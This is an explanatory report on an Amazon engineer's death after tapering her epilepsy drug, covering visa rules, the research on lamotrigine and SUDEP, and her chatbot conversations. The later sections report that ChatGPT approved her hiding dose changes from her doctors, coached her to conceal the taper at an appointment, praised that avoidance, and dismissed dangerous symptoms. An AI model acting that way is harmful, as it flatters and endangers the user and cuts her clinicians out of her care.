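### Rule changes that raised the stakes

In September 2025, two months before Wan heard about the layoff, President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on new H-1B petitions. USCIS clarified in October that the payment did not apply to a worker already in the country who changed employers while in valid status. It could apply if the worker had left the country, or if the agency found that the worker's status had lapsed before the new employer filed.

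For someone in Wan's position, a petition filed during the grace period would carry the usual fees, but one filed after she had gone back to China could cost the employer $100,000 more. Few companies would pay that for an engineer returning from four years of sick leave. Before the change, a worker who missed the deadline could go home and keep applying for US jobs with a fair chance of returning, but the new fee made that much less likely.

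Immigration lawyers also reported during 2025 that some laid-off workers had received notices to appear in immigration court before their 60-day grace period ended. A minority of workers seem to have received these notices, and there is no sign that Wan did. Still, the notices made the grace period look less dependable to anyone reading about it that winter.

Enforcement tightened further after her death. On October 8, 2026, the Labor Department suspended Microsoft from the programme that companies use to sponsor foreign workers for permanent residence, and stopped processing its pending applications. The government accused the company of abusing foreign worker programmes (Bishop and Stiffler, 2026, *Microsoft responds to Trump administration accusation that it abuses foreign worker programs*). Microsoft is Seattle's other technology giant and an obvious place for a former Amazon engineer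 to apply. The suspension did not affect Wan's own job search, but someone in her position today would find it harder to restart a green card case there.

Four Meta employees on visas also risked having to leave the US after the company cut their jobs, according to *Meta layoffs put four employees on visa at risk of leaving US* (Chowdhury, 2026). A judge hearing a discrimination lawsuit that involves Meta's use of AI asked the company to explain the layoffs. The claim is about how an employer chooses whom to dismiss, and Wan's parents have not raised that question about Amazon.

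Amazon has continued to cut jobs. *Amazon layoffs hit Washington* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that the company planned to eliminate 121 jobs in the state in September 2026. On December 1 it cut more corporate positions, in retail, books, Kindle, human resources and its service for business customers, according to the Gujarati newspaper Akila News (2026). The newspaper also reports that Indian employees were worried about the 60-day limit and delays to green card sponsorship. Layoffs can cause such delays because a company that has recently laid off workers in the same occupation and area must notify them of the opening and consider those who are qualified before it can sponsor a foreigner for the job. Some companies suspend new cases instead.

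### Job loss and health

Researchers have mostly studied the health effects of job loss in the general workforce, where few people also risk losing their right to live in the country. The best-known American study is *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009), by the economists Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter. They matched Pennsylvania workers' employment records from the 1970s and 1980s to death records. Among men who had held their jobs for years, death rates in the year after a layoff were 50% to 100% higher than expected. The effect shrank quickly but was still detectable 20 years later.

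Those men had little in common with Wan. Many had worked in heavy industry, whereas she had been on leave for years and was still employed when she died. We can therefore infer almost nothing about her individual risk from the study. It does make it plausible that a layoff can damage health soon afterward, through stress, lost income or worse medical care. Visa holders could fare better than average, because many are young and highly educated, or worse, because they have so little time to recover.

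For someone with epilepsy, the most practical danger of a layoff is often losing health insurance. Most working-age Americans get theirs through an employer. Federal law lets people who lose a job at a large company keep the same insurance, usually for up to 18 months, but they may have to pay the full premium plus a 2% charge. Wan had been asking ChatGPT about insurance and disability benefits since 2023. If her insurance came through Amazon, the layoff also threatened her ability to pay for lamotrigine and the specialists who prescribed it. Published accounts of the case don't describe her insurance, so it is impossible to judge how much this worried her.

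## The epilepsy drug and her speech

### Her belief and the drug's record

Bowen Wan felt that lamotrigine slowed her speech and thinking. Software companies commonly ask applicants to solve timed programming problems while explaining their reasoning aloud, and she would have to do this in English. She worried about both the technical tests and the conversation, 凤凰网 reports. Her job and work permission were both due to end on February 11, 2026, according to the complaint, as reported by the Israeli news site ynet in *אל תספרי לרופא* (2026).

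According to the complaint, she had trouble finding words in English, Mandarin and the Wu dialect she grew up with in Jiangsu, a province on China's east coast.

Her father thought the drug was helping. He also knew she had sometimes changed how she took earlier medicines, because the side effects bothered her or the drugs did not seem to work. When he begged her on the phone to listen to her doctors, she replied that they did not care what the side effects did to her life, according to ИноСМИ.

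Both could be right, since a drug can control seizures and still make it harder to speak. On lamotrigine, Wan's seizures had fallen from almost every day to several a month. If "almost every day" means about 25 a month and "several" means four or five, his seizures had fallen by roughly 80%. Researchers in epilepsy drug trials usually count a patient as a responder if seizures fall by at least half.

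A drug that works this well is hard to replace, and Wan had already tried several drugs. In *Early Identification of Refractory Epilepsy* (2000), Patrick Kwan and Martin Brodie reported on 470 previously untreated patients in Glasgow. The first drug stopped seizures in 47% of them, the second in another 13%, and a third drug or a combination in only 4%.

Her seizure count is approximate, because patients miss many of their own seizures. *Epilepsy: Accuracy of Patient Seizure Counts* (2007), by Christian Hoppe and colleagues, compared patients' diaries with video and brainwave recordings. The patients had failed to note more than half of their seizures, and 86% of those during sleep. Wan seems to have lived alone, so she may have had more seizures than she or her doctors knew about, both before and after lamotrigine began to help.

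### How lamotrigine works

A nerve cell fires when sodium flows into it through channels in its membrane. Each channel opens for about a thousandth of a second, then becomes inactive and needs a moment to reset before it can open again. Lamotrigine attaches mainly to inactive channels and delays the reset.

When a cell fires at an ordinary rate, its channels are reset most of the time, so the drug has little effect. During a seizure, cells fire in long, rapid bursts, and many of their channels are inactive at any moment. Lamotrigine holds those channels shut, and the burst dies out. The drug also reduces the release of glutamate, the main chemical that nerve cells use to excite one another.

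This selectivity explains why most people can think and speak normally on a drug that suppresses seizures. It is imperfect, and patients on high doses often report dizziness, double vision or unsteadiness. Topiramate, another antiseizure drug, also acts on sodium channels, but it has several other actions, including strengthening the brain's main inhibitory signal. Researchers have not established which of these makes topiramate impair language so much more.

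### What trials found about language and thinking

Most trials have compared lamotrigine with another drug. One common measure is verbal fluency, in which people have a minute to name as many words as they can that begin with a given letter or belong to a category such as animals. This test is a reasonable proxy for the difficulty Wan described.

In *Cognitive Effects of Topiramate, Gabapentin, and Lamotrigine in Healthy Young Adults* (1999), Roy Martin and colleagues gave 17 healthy young adults one of the three drugs. Verbal fluency fell by about half after a single dose of topiramate. People on the other two drugs showed no such drop, and after four weeks only the topiramate group still had problems.

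Kimford Meador and colleagues ran two larger trials in which each healthy volunteer took both of the drugs being compared, at different times. Neither the volunteers nor the testers knew which drug was being taken. In *Differential Cognitive and Behavioral Effects of Carbamazepine and Lamotrigine* (2001), 25 people took 150 milligrams of lamotrigine a day in one period and an average of about 700 milligrams a day of carbamazepine, an older antiseizure drug, in another. They did better with lamotrigine on 19 of 40 measures and better with carbamazepine on none.

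*Cognitive and Behavioral Effects of Lamotrigine and Topiramate in Healthy Volunteers* (2005) reports on 47 people whose target dose of each drug was 300 milligrams a day. Meador and colleagues also compared the volunteers' results on each drug with their results on neither.

| Comparison across 41 measures | Better on the first | Better on the second |
|---|---|---|
| Lamotrigine against topiramate | 33 | 0 |
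| No drug against topiramate | 36 | 0 |
| No drug against lamotrigine | 7 | 4 |

The last row matters most for Wan. Lamotrigine had far milder effects than topiramate, but the volunteers still did slightly worse on it than on no drug. With so many measures, a few differences in each direction could be due to chance.

David Blum and colleagues studied 192 people with epilepsy in *Cognitive Effects of Lamotrigine Compared with Topiramate in Patients with Epilepsy* (2006). The patients were already taking one drug and added either lamotrigine (target dose 500 milligrams a day) or topiramate (target dose 300 milligrams a day). After 16 weeks, the lamotrigine group did better on a combined score that included verbal fluency.

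The patients taking 500 milligrams probably had less lamotrigine in their blood than someone taking Wan's 400 milligrams alone. They were also taking carbamazepine or phenytoin, which make the liver clear lamotrigine faster and lower its level in the blood by about 40%. Their exposure was closer to that of someone taking 300 milligrams alone. If Wan took no drug with that effect, she had more lamotrigine in her blood than the typical participant in any of these trials.

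Averages can also hide a minority who react badly. In the manufacturer's early trials, summarised on the US label, about 3% of the 711 patients who added lamotrigine to their other drugs reported a speech disorder, against almost none of the 419 who added a placebo. The category is broad and can include slurring. Marco Mula and colleagues found word-finding trouble in 31 of 431 patients on topiramate, or 7%, in *Topiramate and Word-Finding Difficulties in Patients with Epilepsy* (2003). The two figures come from different kinds of study, so they are only roughly comparable.

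People can also think better after stopping antiseizure drugs. In *Consequences of Antiepileptic Drug Withdrawal* (2008), Morten Lossius and colleagues randomly assigned 160 Norwegian patients to stay on their drug or gradually switch to a placebo. The share with entirely normal results on cognitive tests rose from 11% to 28% among those who stopped and hardly changed among those who continued. But everyone in the trial had been free of seizures for at least two years and took only one drug, in most cases carbamazepine. Even so, 15% of those who stopped had a seizure within a year, compared with 7% of those who continued.

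Wan's belief was therefore reasonable, though lamotrigine was probably not the whole explanation. Cara states as fact that the drug sometimes affected her language and word-finding, but no published test result establishes that.

### Other possible causes

Epilepsy often impairs language even without medication. Juri-Alexander Witt and Christoph Helmstaedter tested 247 people with new, untreated epilepsy and found that about half had problems with attention and planning, and about half had problems with memory (*Should Cognition Be Screened in New-Onset Epilepsies?*, 2012). Trouble naming things is especially common when seizures start in the temporal lobe on the side of the brain that handles language, usually the left.

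Two details suggest that Wan's seizures involved language areas. Her doctors had considered brain surgery, which is mostly offered to people whose seizures start in one identifiable place. She also said that during the seizure on her father's call, she could hear his voice but hardly make out the words, and then could not answer him. A seizure that disrupts both understanding and speech probably reached the language network, and her brain scans and recordings would show whether it started there.

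A seizure can also leave a person slow and struggling to find words for hours, occasionally for a day or more. With several known seizures a month, and perhaps others in her sleep, Wan could have spent a good part of each month recovering from them. In that case, lamotrigine was protecting her speech by preventing seizures, and a lower dose would have made her worse.

Other medicines could have contributed, including the antidepressant she had asked ChatGPT about in 2025. Some antidepressants cause drowsiness or poor concentration. Doctors have also described two patients who developed lamotrigine side effects after adding sertraline, a common antidepressant, apparently because it raised their blood levels of lamotrigine. A second antiseizure drug, if she was taking one, could also have contributed.

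Depression slows speech and makes concentrating harder, and anxiety takes up attention that a speaker needs to find words. Both also change how people judge their own abilities. In *Subjective Perception of Cognition Is Related to Mood and Not Performance* (2009), Susan Marino and colleagues compared patients' and volunteers' opinions of their own thinking with their mood and test scores. Some participants were taking lamotrigine. These opinions were related to mood in 59% of the comparisons and to test scores in 2%. Wan was isolated, on an antidepressant and about to lose her job, so she could have felt slower than she was.

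She was also often awake late into the night. Lack of sleep makes it harder to find words and can bring on seizures, so it could have harmed her speech in both ways.

Speaking a second language is the least convincing of the alternative explanations. Wan had studied English since she was seven, when she taught herself from a CD-ROM, according to ynet, and had used it through a degree and a job in the United States. Most people are slower in a second language, and she had spoken little English since 2021, but that cannot explain difficulty in Wu. Four years of seeing few people could have made her rusty in all her languages, though she still spoke to her parents regularly.

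Her trouble finding words probably began before she was taking a high dose of lamotrigine, though the drug may have made it worse. The Times describes her parents waiting while she searched for words during the years of isolation that began in 2021, apparently before 2023. Her seizures were frequent then, and she was trying other drugs. However, her worry about interviews followed about a year of rising doses, which fits a side effect of lamotrigine.

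The taper was a crude test of her theory. If lamotrigine had been the main cause, her speech should have improved as the dose fell. Instead she reported difficulty reading and, after she stopped taking the drug, fatigue and trouble speaking. This is only moderate evidence against the theory, because more seizures or withdrawal effects could have hidden an improvement.

### What could have told the causes apart

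Doctors could have checked most of these explanations while she stayed on the drug.

| Possible cause | Useful check | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Lamotrigine | Blood level, and the same language tests before and after a small supervised change in dose | A high level, or scores that move with the dose |
| Epilepsy | Brain scans, full cognitive testing and records from before lamotrigine | Weak naming that predates the drug |
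| Unnoticed seizures | Several days of video and brainwave recording | Seizures at night, with worse speech the next day |
| Another medicine | Review of start dates and interactions | Trouble that began or grew after a new prescription |
| Depression or anxiety | Standard questionnaires alongside cognitive tests | Strong complaints with normal scores |
| Poor sleep | Sleep diary or sleep study | Better speech after better sleep |
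| Second language | Naming tests in Wu, Mandarin and English | Trouble mainly in English |

Several causes could have been present at once, and some of these checks take weeks to arrange. A blood level and EpiTrack are simpler. EpiTrack is a screening test that Helmstaedter and a colleague developed to monitor the cognitive effects of epilepsy drugs. It takes about 15 minutes and includes verbal fluency. Her doctors could have repeated it after any change in treatment, but they would have had to allow for people improving a little with practice.

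### What she could have done with her doctors' help

A dose review would have started with the level of lamotrigine in Wan's blood. Lawrence Hirsch and colleagues studied 811 patients for *Correlating Lamotrigine Serum Concentrations with Tolerability in Patients with Epilepsy* (2004). Side effects bad enough to require a change of dose were uncommon below 10 micrograms per millilitre and became more frequent as levels rose. At the average rate of clearance, a person of about 60 kilograms taking 400 milligrams a day and no other drugs would have a level of roughly 8 to 10. Levels vary widely between people, so Wan's could have been well above that.

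If her lamotrigine level was high, her neurologist could have tried a small reduction and monitored her seizures. Contraceptive pills containing oestrogen can halve that level, so starting or stopping one can make a dose that had worked too low or too high. Extended-release lamotrigine avoids the peak a few hours after an ordinary tablet, which helps some people whose symptoms come and go with each dose.

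Wan could also have switched to another drug, such as levetiracetam. It generally has little effect on language, but it makes some people irritable or depressed, which would have been a drawback for someone already taking an antidepressant. Her history of failed drugs also made any change risky. Neurologists usually build up the new drug before withdrawing the old one, to keep the patient protected, so the switch could easily have taken longer than her job search.

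Surgery might have reduced her need for medicine, but it could also have harmed her speech. In *Neuropsychological Outcomes after Epilepsy Surgery* (2011), a review of the results of epilepsy operations, Elisabeth Sherman and colleagues found that about a third of patients who had surgery on the left temporal lobe became worse at naming things.

She could also have asked employers to change the interviews. The Americans with Disabilities Act covers job applicants at companies with 15 or more workers, regardless of citizenship. Under federal regulations, epilepsy should nearly always qualify as a disability. Employers must make reasonable adjustments to their hiring process unless these would cause undue hardship. For Wan, the adjustments could have included written questions, extra time on coding tests, breaks, or typing some of her answers.

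To get an adjustment, she would have had to tell the recruiter about a medical condition. The employer could then have asked for a doctor's letter if the need was not obvious. It could not lawfully have rejected her for having epilepsy or for making the request. But applicants rarely learn why a company turned them down, so discrimination at this stage is hard to prove. Employers can also insist on abilities essential to the job, but many software engineers spend much of their day writing, which would have strengthened her case for a partly written interview.

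Interview adjustments were the option that best suited her deadline. She could have requested them within days, and they would have helped whatever the cause of her speech trouble.

### Why stopping was dangerous

Suddenly stopping an antiseizure drug can provoke seizures because the brain has adapted to the drug. These seizures sometimes come in clusters or without a pause between them. Tapering the dose gradually lowers this risk, but the patient still loses the drug's protection.

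The more important risk here is the second one, that stopping the drug would leave her epilepsy uncontrolled. The complaint alleges that the plan went against the approved guidance for lamotrigine, ynet reports. The plan met the label's two-week minimum, which EconoTimes cites, but no doctor had decided that she should stop. Poolos, her epilepsy specialist, told the Times that telling her to stop a drug that was clearly working would have been malpractice, according to 凤凰网. On that view, spreading the same plan over six months would have made the withdrawal less abrupt but still left her with uncontrolled epilepsy.

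Research on withdrawal supports him. Doctors normally consider taking adults off antiseizure drugs only after at least two years without a seizure, and even then many relapse. In *Randomised Study of Antiepileptic Drug Withdrawal in Patients in Remission* (1991), Britain's Medical Research Council assigned 1,013 such patients to continue treatment or stop slowly. Two years later, 22% of those assigned to continue and 41% of those assigned to stop had had another seizure. Wan was still having several seizures a month on the full dose, so her chance of staying well without it was far smaller.

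SUDEP is rare overall, but more seizures mean a higher risk. In *Sudden Unexpected Death in Epilepsy Incidence Rates and Risk Factors* (2017), written for two American medical societies, Cynthia Harden and colleagues estimated about 1.2 deaths a year for every 1,000 adults with epilepsy. The rate is much higher in severe cases. In *Sudden Unexpected Death in Epilepsy: Current Knowledge and Future Directions* (2008), Torbjörn Tomson and colleagues reported 6.3 to 9.3 deaths a year for every 1,000 people who were candidates for epilepsy surgery or whose seizures continued after it.

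The largest known risk factor for sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP) is the tonic-clonic seizure, a convulsion in which the whole body stiffens and then jerks. Harden and colleagues found that people who had three or more a year were about 15 times as likely to die of SUDEP as those who had none. In *Clinical Risk Factors in SUDEP* (2020), Olafur Sveinsson and colleagues compared 255 SUDEP deaths in Sweden with 1,148 living patients. Having had a tonic-clonic seizure in the past year was associated with a 27-fold increase in risk, and living alone with a fivefold increase. People who had only other types of seizure had no clear increase in risk.

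Wan's seizure on the phone, in which she went silent and later came round, sounds like one of those other types. She may have faced a lower risk on lamotrigine than her seizure count suggests. Without the drug, a seizure that would have stayed in one part of the brain is more likely to spread and become a convulsion. Hospitals use this effect when they plan surgery, reducing patients' drugs to record their seizures while staff watch around the clock with emergency medicine at hand. Wan cut her medication further than many of those patients do, and she was at home with nobody to help her.

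Convulsions can kill by stopping a person's breathing. For *Incidence and Mechanisms of Cardiorespiratory Arrests in Epilepsy Monitoring Units* (2013), Philippe Ryvlin and colleagues collected deaths in hospital monitoring units, including ten with detailed recordings. In all ten, a tonic-clonic seizure ended, breathing faltered and stopped within minutes, and then the heart stopped. James Tao and colleagues reviewed 253 sudden unexpected deaths in epilepsy (SUDEP) and found that 73% of the people had been lying face down. Cara reports that a family friend found Wan face down in bed. His position is consistent with a death after a convulsion at night, but nobody saw him have one.

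The most direct evidence that drug treatment prevents such deaths comes from trials in people whose existing drugs were not controlling their seizures. Ryvlin and colleagues pooled 112 of these trials in *Risk of Sudden Unexpected Death in Epilepsy in Patients Given Adjunctive Antiepileptic Treatment for Refractory Seizures* (2011). The SUDEP rate was 6.9 per 1,000 patient-years among people who added a placebo and 0.9 among those who added an effective dose of a new drug. The trials recorded only 20 such deaths, so the sevenfold difference is an imprecise estimate. But people were randomly assigned to the groups, so differences in how ill they were at the start are unlikely to explain it.

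Dale Hesdorffer and colleagues pooled earlier studies in *Do Antiepileptic Drugs or Generalized Tonic-Clonic Seizure Frequency Increase SUDEP Risk?* (2012). After accounting for how often people had convulsions, they found that neither lamotrigine nor any other drug they examined raised the risk of SUDEP. Some researchers had previously suspected that lamotrigine did, particularly in women.

Even at the rate for the highest-risk groups, 9.3 deaths per 1,000 people a year, the chance of SUDEP in the four weeks between the start of the taper and Wan's death was about 1 in 1,400. Dying from her ordinary risk alone just as she came off the drug would therefore have been a considerable coincidence. But the public knows of her because she died, and among all the people with epilepsy who use ChatGPT, some will die during a change of medicine from causes unrelated to the change.

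Stopping lamotrigine is also hard to undo. A high starting dose can cause a severe and sometimes fatal skin reaction, so doctors increase the dose over weeks. According to the US label, a patient who has been off the drug for more than five half-lives should start again from the beginning. The half-life is the time the body takes to clear half of the drug, which is a little over a day for lamotrigine taken alone. For about five or six days after Wan's last dose, a doctor might therefore have been able to return her to an effective dose quickly. She was probably still within that period when she asked ChatGPT, during her last days, whether to resume the drug.

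### The drug level after her death

The complaint's figure of 0.64 micrograms per millilitre is less than a tenth of the 8 to 10 that a 60-kilogram person might have on 400 milligrams a day. Taking about 30 milligrams a day steadily would produce a similar level. Stopping completely a few days earlier would also do so, which is consistent with the chat logs.

A single missed dose cannot easily explain a level of 0.64. The drug has a half-life of about 25 hours, so someone who stopped abruptly at a level of 8 would take nearly four days to fall that low.

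The 0.64 figure is approximate. Laboratories base their ranges on samples from living patients, but after death drugs can move between blood and tissue, and some break down. Wan's body lay undiscovered for about two days. The result can also depend on which part of the body the blood comes from. These effects are unlikely to have turned a normal level into one so low.

The laboratory's range of 3 to 14 is also only a guide to treatment. Some people have no seizures at levels below 3, and others have them at levels above 14. For Wan, the best benchmark would be her own level in late 2025, when her seizures had fallen to a few a month.

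The blood test she declined on January 29, 13 days into the taper, would have been more useful than the one after her death. Her doctor could have noticed a falling lamotrigine level about two weeks before she died, while she was still taking some of the drug.

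## How job worries entered the medication conversations

### The antidepressant in May 2025

In May 2025, six months before she learned that Amazon would lay her off, Bowen Wan asked ChatGPT how her new antidepressant might affect her thinking. She hoped to return to writing software and feared that the drug would get in the way, 凤凰网 reports in its summary of the New York Times investigation.

ChatGPT compared drugs and doses for Wan and helped her draft a request to Nicholas Poolos, her epilepsy specialist. Poolos agreed to change the medicine, but he thought the dose she had proposed was too low to have any effect.

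Wan relayed her prescriber's answer to ChatGPT, which suggested that she let him prescribe what he thought right and then decide for herself how little to start with. She asked whether she could take less than he prescribed and not tell him. ChatGPT answered yes and described this as something some doctors tacitly accept. Several medical professionals told the Times that they had never heard of such a practice and would not recommend it.

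The reply was partly right, because doctors often start an antidepressant at a low dose and raise it over some weeks, and a few let the patient set the pace. But those doctors know what the patient is taking. A doctor who doesn't know may conclude that a drug has failed when the patient never took enough of it, and then raise the dose or add another medicine. Poolos was also managing Wan's lamotrigine, and some antidepressants can change its level in the blood.

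Reports show that Wan was prepared to take less medication than her prescriber had directed, and that ChatGPT had approved of her hiding this from him. They do not establish whether she went on to take less. Colliander, who also draws on the Times, writes that the chatbot was helping her get around her doctors long before she died.

In May 2025 she had no upcoming interviews and no deadline for finding a sponsor, so the layoff cannot explain why she wanted a lower dose than her doctor advised or why she considered keeping it from him. But her job mattered even then, because she wanted a clear head when she returned to it.

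### The request in January

In January 2026 Wan told ChatGPT that she wanted to take less lamotrigine so that she would express herself better in job interviews.

The complaint gives the same motive, according to EconoTimes. Cara adds that she was afraid of going through the green card process with the side effects. It is uncertain how much of her speech trouble was due to lamotrigine, but ChatGPT endorsed her idea without any test of that.

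The conversation lasted several hours, according to 凤凰网. Wan kept asking questions, and ChatGPT kept producing new timetables for lowering the dose, with forecasts of how her speech would improve. Its early replies included advice to consult a doctor, but it gradually replaced that advice with praise for managing her own treatment.

The forecasts probably mattered as much as the praise. Until then, Wan had a suspicion about her medicine and hoped to speak better. Now she had a forecast with a timetable, which she could plan a job search around. But ChatGPT had no way to know how much of her trouble speaking came from the drug, so it couldn't predict how much a lower dose would help.

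When Wan wrote that she distrusted doctors, ChatGPT replied that their advice often came from a wish to avoid risk and might not reflect what was best for her. Doctors do sometimes give cautious advice to protect themselves, but the main risk in this case was to Wan, whose seizures could return.

Law360 reports that Wan's parents, in their lawsuit, hold ChatGPT responsible for designing the plan that began on January 16. Wan also shaped the plan by repeatedly asking for the next version, and ChatGPT turned what she wanted into doses and dates.

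According to accounts of her request, she wanted to reduce the drug rather than stop it. The accounts do not make clear whether she or ChatGPT first proposed stopping completely. Her worry about interviews was a much stronger reason to try a lower dose than to stop, because if the drug was affecting her speech, a smaller cut might have been enough to improve it. When she described the plan to her father a few weeks later, he understood that she was cutting her usual dose by a quarter.

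### How well the plan fitted her deadline

The 25-day plan was due to finish on about February 10, a day before Wan's job and work permission ended, according to the dates in the complaint. The timing may be a coincidence, but it is also what one would expect if the plan was paced to meet that deadline.

If so, the plan was badly suited to its purpose. To have a new sponsor by February 11, she needed to interview in the second half of January, when her dose would be falling and her risk of a seizure rising. Any full benefit to her speech would come only at the deadline. Even someone convinced that lamotrigine slowed her down would have done better to keep taking the same dose until the interviews were over.

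The plan makes more sense if she expected to keep looking for work after February 11. The 60-day grace period could have allowed her to stay until about April 12, so she could have interviewed in late February and March, after the taper. Reports mention only future interviews and name no company that had invited her to one, so either reading is possible.

On either reading, ChatGPT could have helped by comparing the dates of the taper with those of the job search, which would have shown that they conflicted. In the exchanges that reporters describe, it answered her question about the dose but did not point out that the most dangerous weeks were also the weeks when she most needed to be well.

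### The appointment on January 29

Thirteen days into the taper, Wan saw her primary-care doctor. ChatGPT had told her beforehand not to mention what it called the "Lam reduction plan", according to Cara's account of the complaint. She didn't mention it, and she declined the blood test. ChatGPT then praised her for a "very robust avoidance strategy".

The quoted phrases come from the lawyers' selection of the chat logs. 凤凰网 reports that the Times, which has the full logs, also found that ChatGPT approved of Wan hiding the plan from this doctor. Both accounts rely on the same written record. It is less clear whether Wan asked how to handle the visit or ChatGPT raised it unprompted.

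Her deadline gave her a practical reason to hide the taper. A doctor who knew about it would very likely have contacted Poolos and urged her to return to her usual dose. She thought returning to that dose would reverse the improvement in her speech, with 13 days left before her job ended. But she had also considered hiding a lower dose from Poolos in May, when she had no such deadline.

Many patients withhold information from their doctors even when no chatbot is involved. Andrea Gurmankin Levy and colleagues surveyed about 4,500 American adults in two groups for *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information to Clinicians* (2018). In the two groups, 61% and 81% said they had withheld relevant information. The most common reason was that they did not want the clinician to judge or lecture them. Many also did not want to hear how harmful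 their behaviour was.

Wan's reluctance to mention the taper was therefore ordinary. Most people who feel such reluctance also have some doubts about it, which can lead them to tell the clinician during the appointment. Wan was advised before the visit not to mention the taper and was congratulated afterward. The complaint treats this as one of the most serious parts of the case, reasonably so, because the visit is the last reported time a clinician saw her.

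### The question about the green card examination

Wan also asked ChatGPT how her dose of lamotrigine would look on the medical examination for a green card. Applicants must report their medical history and current medicines, so she had good reason to expect questions about her epilepsy.

Epilepsy alone does not bar someone from getting a green card, but the examining doctor can record a serious long-term illness. Immigration officers may then consider the applicant's health when judging whether they are likely to depend on public money. In November 2025, the month Wan learned of the layoff, KFF Health News reported that the State Department had told visa officers abroad to give more weight to chronic conditions, including neurological diseases. That instruction did not cover people applying from inside the United States, as Wan hoped to do, but it would have mattered if she had returned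 to China and applied there.

Her fear was therefore understandable, but stopping lamotrigine was a poor response to it, because she would still have had to report her epilepsy. A doctor would have been more reassured by a patient whose treatment was working than by one who had just stopped it and was having blackouts.

The green card also explains little about the speed of the taper. The layoff had stalled her application, so no examination was close. Her speech might have mattered if the immigration service had called her to an interview, as it can with applicants, but that was at least months away.

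### The call with her father

In early February, more than two weeks into the taper, Wan's father begged her on the phone to listen to her doctors. She answered that the doctors did not care what the side effects did to her life. Then she fell silent, and he believed she was having a seizure.

She did not mention visas or interviews in her reported answer. She may have left them out because he already knew about them, or because she did not want to worry him further. She may also have meant her career when she spoke of her life. Taken at face value, however, her answer is the complaint of someone who had been unhappy with her medicines for years, and she gave it while defending her decision to a person she trusted.

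Her father is the only person known to have argued with her about the taper while it was happening. He was in China, was not a doctor, and seems to have thought the cut was smaller than it was, but he was right. The seizure had taken away her speech, the ability she was trying to protect, and someone who saw it happen could tell her so.

### The symptoms she described to ChatGPT

Wan reported her symptoms to ChatGPT as they appeared. The table lists them with the explanations ChatGPT gave and some of the possibilities a doctor would have had to consider.

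| What she described | ChatGPT's explanation | What a doctor would have considered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trouble understanding what she read | Her brain was switching from control by the drug to regulating itself | Seizures, recovery from a seizure, withdrawal or lack of sleep | 凤凰网 |
| Sitting on the sofa with her computer, then lying in bed with no memory of what came between | A kind of low-power state before sleep | A seizure with loss of awareness, or dozing off from exhaustion | 凤凰网 |
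| A strange sensation that may have been a seizure | She had begun to reflect on time, death and identity after coming off the drug | A small seizure, which can cause sudden fear or a sense of unreality | 凤凰网 |
| Fatigue, trouble speaking and possible seizures | Withdrawal | Returning seizures that needed treatment the same day | Cara |
| Pain in her head | Nothing dangerous | The after-effects of a convulsion, an injury from a fall, or an ordinary headache | Colliander |

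The episode on the sofa is the most alarming. For someone with severe epilepsy who is coming off her medicine, a seizure is a likelier explanation than tiredness, and far more dangerous to miss. In some seizures a person loses awareness but keeps moving, and may walk into another room and remember nothing afterwards. 凤凰网 notes that the episode resembled some of Wan's earlier seizures. However, Wan was also sleeping badly, and a tired person can stumble to bed half asleep and forget it.

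Every explanation in ChatGPT's replies treated the symptoms as evidence that the plan was working, so a worse symptom could be mistaken for a further stage of recovery. No symptom short of an emergency could then count as a reason to stop. A doctor supervising a taper, by contrast, agrees with the patient beforehand on which symptoms would mean ending the taper.

It is unclear when the symptoms began. Colliander writes that within days Wan was describing confusion, gaps in time and episodes like her old seizures, but he does not say whether he is counting from the start of the taper or from the appointment on January 29. If the symptoms began soon after January 16, then by that appointment Wan was already having the kind of symptoms her doctor most needed to know about.

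### The 158 worries

The reported discussions of the taper took place in January and February. If nearly all of the 158 or more worries the Times counted fell between January 16 and Wan's last message on February 11, she voiced about six a day.

At her likely 2025 rate of 1,500 messages a week, she would have sent about 5,800 over those 27 days, and the 158 worries would be less than 3% of them. That may be why they changed so little. She raised each one during a long conversation about other things, got an answer and went on to the next subject. Anyone who saw all 158 together would have read them as a frightened patient's doubts.

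The count also suggests that she had not firmly made up her mind and was not using ChatGPT only to carry out a decision, because she kept reopening the question. Some of the 158 were probably requests for reassurance from someone who wanted permission to continue. But someone who needs permission several times a day is not sure of her decision, and a different answer on one of those days might have changed it.

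ChatGPT sometimes told Wan to consult a medical professional or to trust her doctors, according to 凤凰网. Cara also mentions replies that told Wan to talk to her doctor. Wan had therefore read the right advice more than once.

In many of the exchanges about dangerous symptoms, ChatGPT did not suggest that she get help, and it repeatedly told her not to worry. In one reply, which Colliander reports in Swedish, it told her she had no reason at all to be concerned. Its advice about the appointment also weakened its good advice, because a suggestion to see a doctor loses most of its value if the patient has also learned to keep the doctor from finding out.

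The public reports do not show how many of the 158 worries drew a recommendation to get help. That number would be more informative than the total, and the Times or the court could count it from the logs.

### The last exchanges

By February 10 Wan had stopped taking lamotrigine completely. According to the complaint, when she reported symptoms, ChatGPT replied that she was only going through withdrawal and that in most cases the brain would "recover to be clearer, lighter, [and] more emotionally stable" than before the drug.

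In this last stage she asked whether she should start taking the drug again and slow the plan down. She had the symptoms and still had the medicine at home. According to 凤凰网, ChatGPT told her to keep her dose at zero the next day and encouraged her to hold on even if she felt ill, spoke slowly or slept badly.

Slow speech had been the reason for the plan, but ChatGPT's replies now presented it as a discomfort to put up with for the plan's sake. Her job and visa do not come up in the exchanges that reporters have described from these days. That may be because journalists and lawyers chose the passages about symptoms. It could also be because she felt so ill that job interviews no longer mattered much to her.

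By the complaint's dates, Wan's employment at Amazon ended on February 11. That evening she sent her last message, about the pain in her head, and ChatGPT answered that it was not dangerous. Headaches are common after a convulsion and also after a bad night, and no one could have told from a typed description which had caused hers. A nurse on a telephone advice line who knew that she had severe epilepsy, had just stopped her medicine and might be having seizures would have sent her to a hospital that night.

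According to Cara, the complaint also says that lamotrigine pills were "strewn across the floor" when a family friend found her. She could have tried to take the drug again at the end, or knocked over a bottle during a seizure. The blood test makes it unlikely that she had absorbed much. In a person of about 60 kilograms, her old daily dose would have raised the level by roughly 5 to 7 micrograms per millilitre within a few hours, and the laboratory found 0.64. She could still have swallowed some shortly before she died.

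### What each worry explains

The layoff best explains when Wan asked about cutting lamotrigine. She had spent about a year on rising doses, and none of the reported exchanges from that year concern cutting the drug. She asked about it two months after Amazon told her she was losing her job, and she gave job interviews as her reason. She also reached her highest dose at about the same time, so the side effects may have become intolerable then. Both the layoff and the higher dose probably contributed, but only the job search explains her concern with how she would sound to an interviewer.

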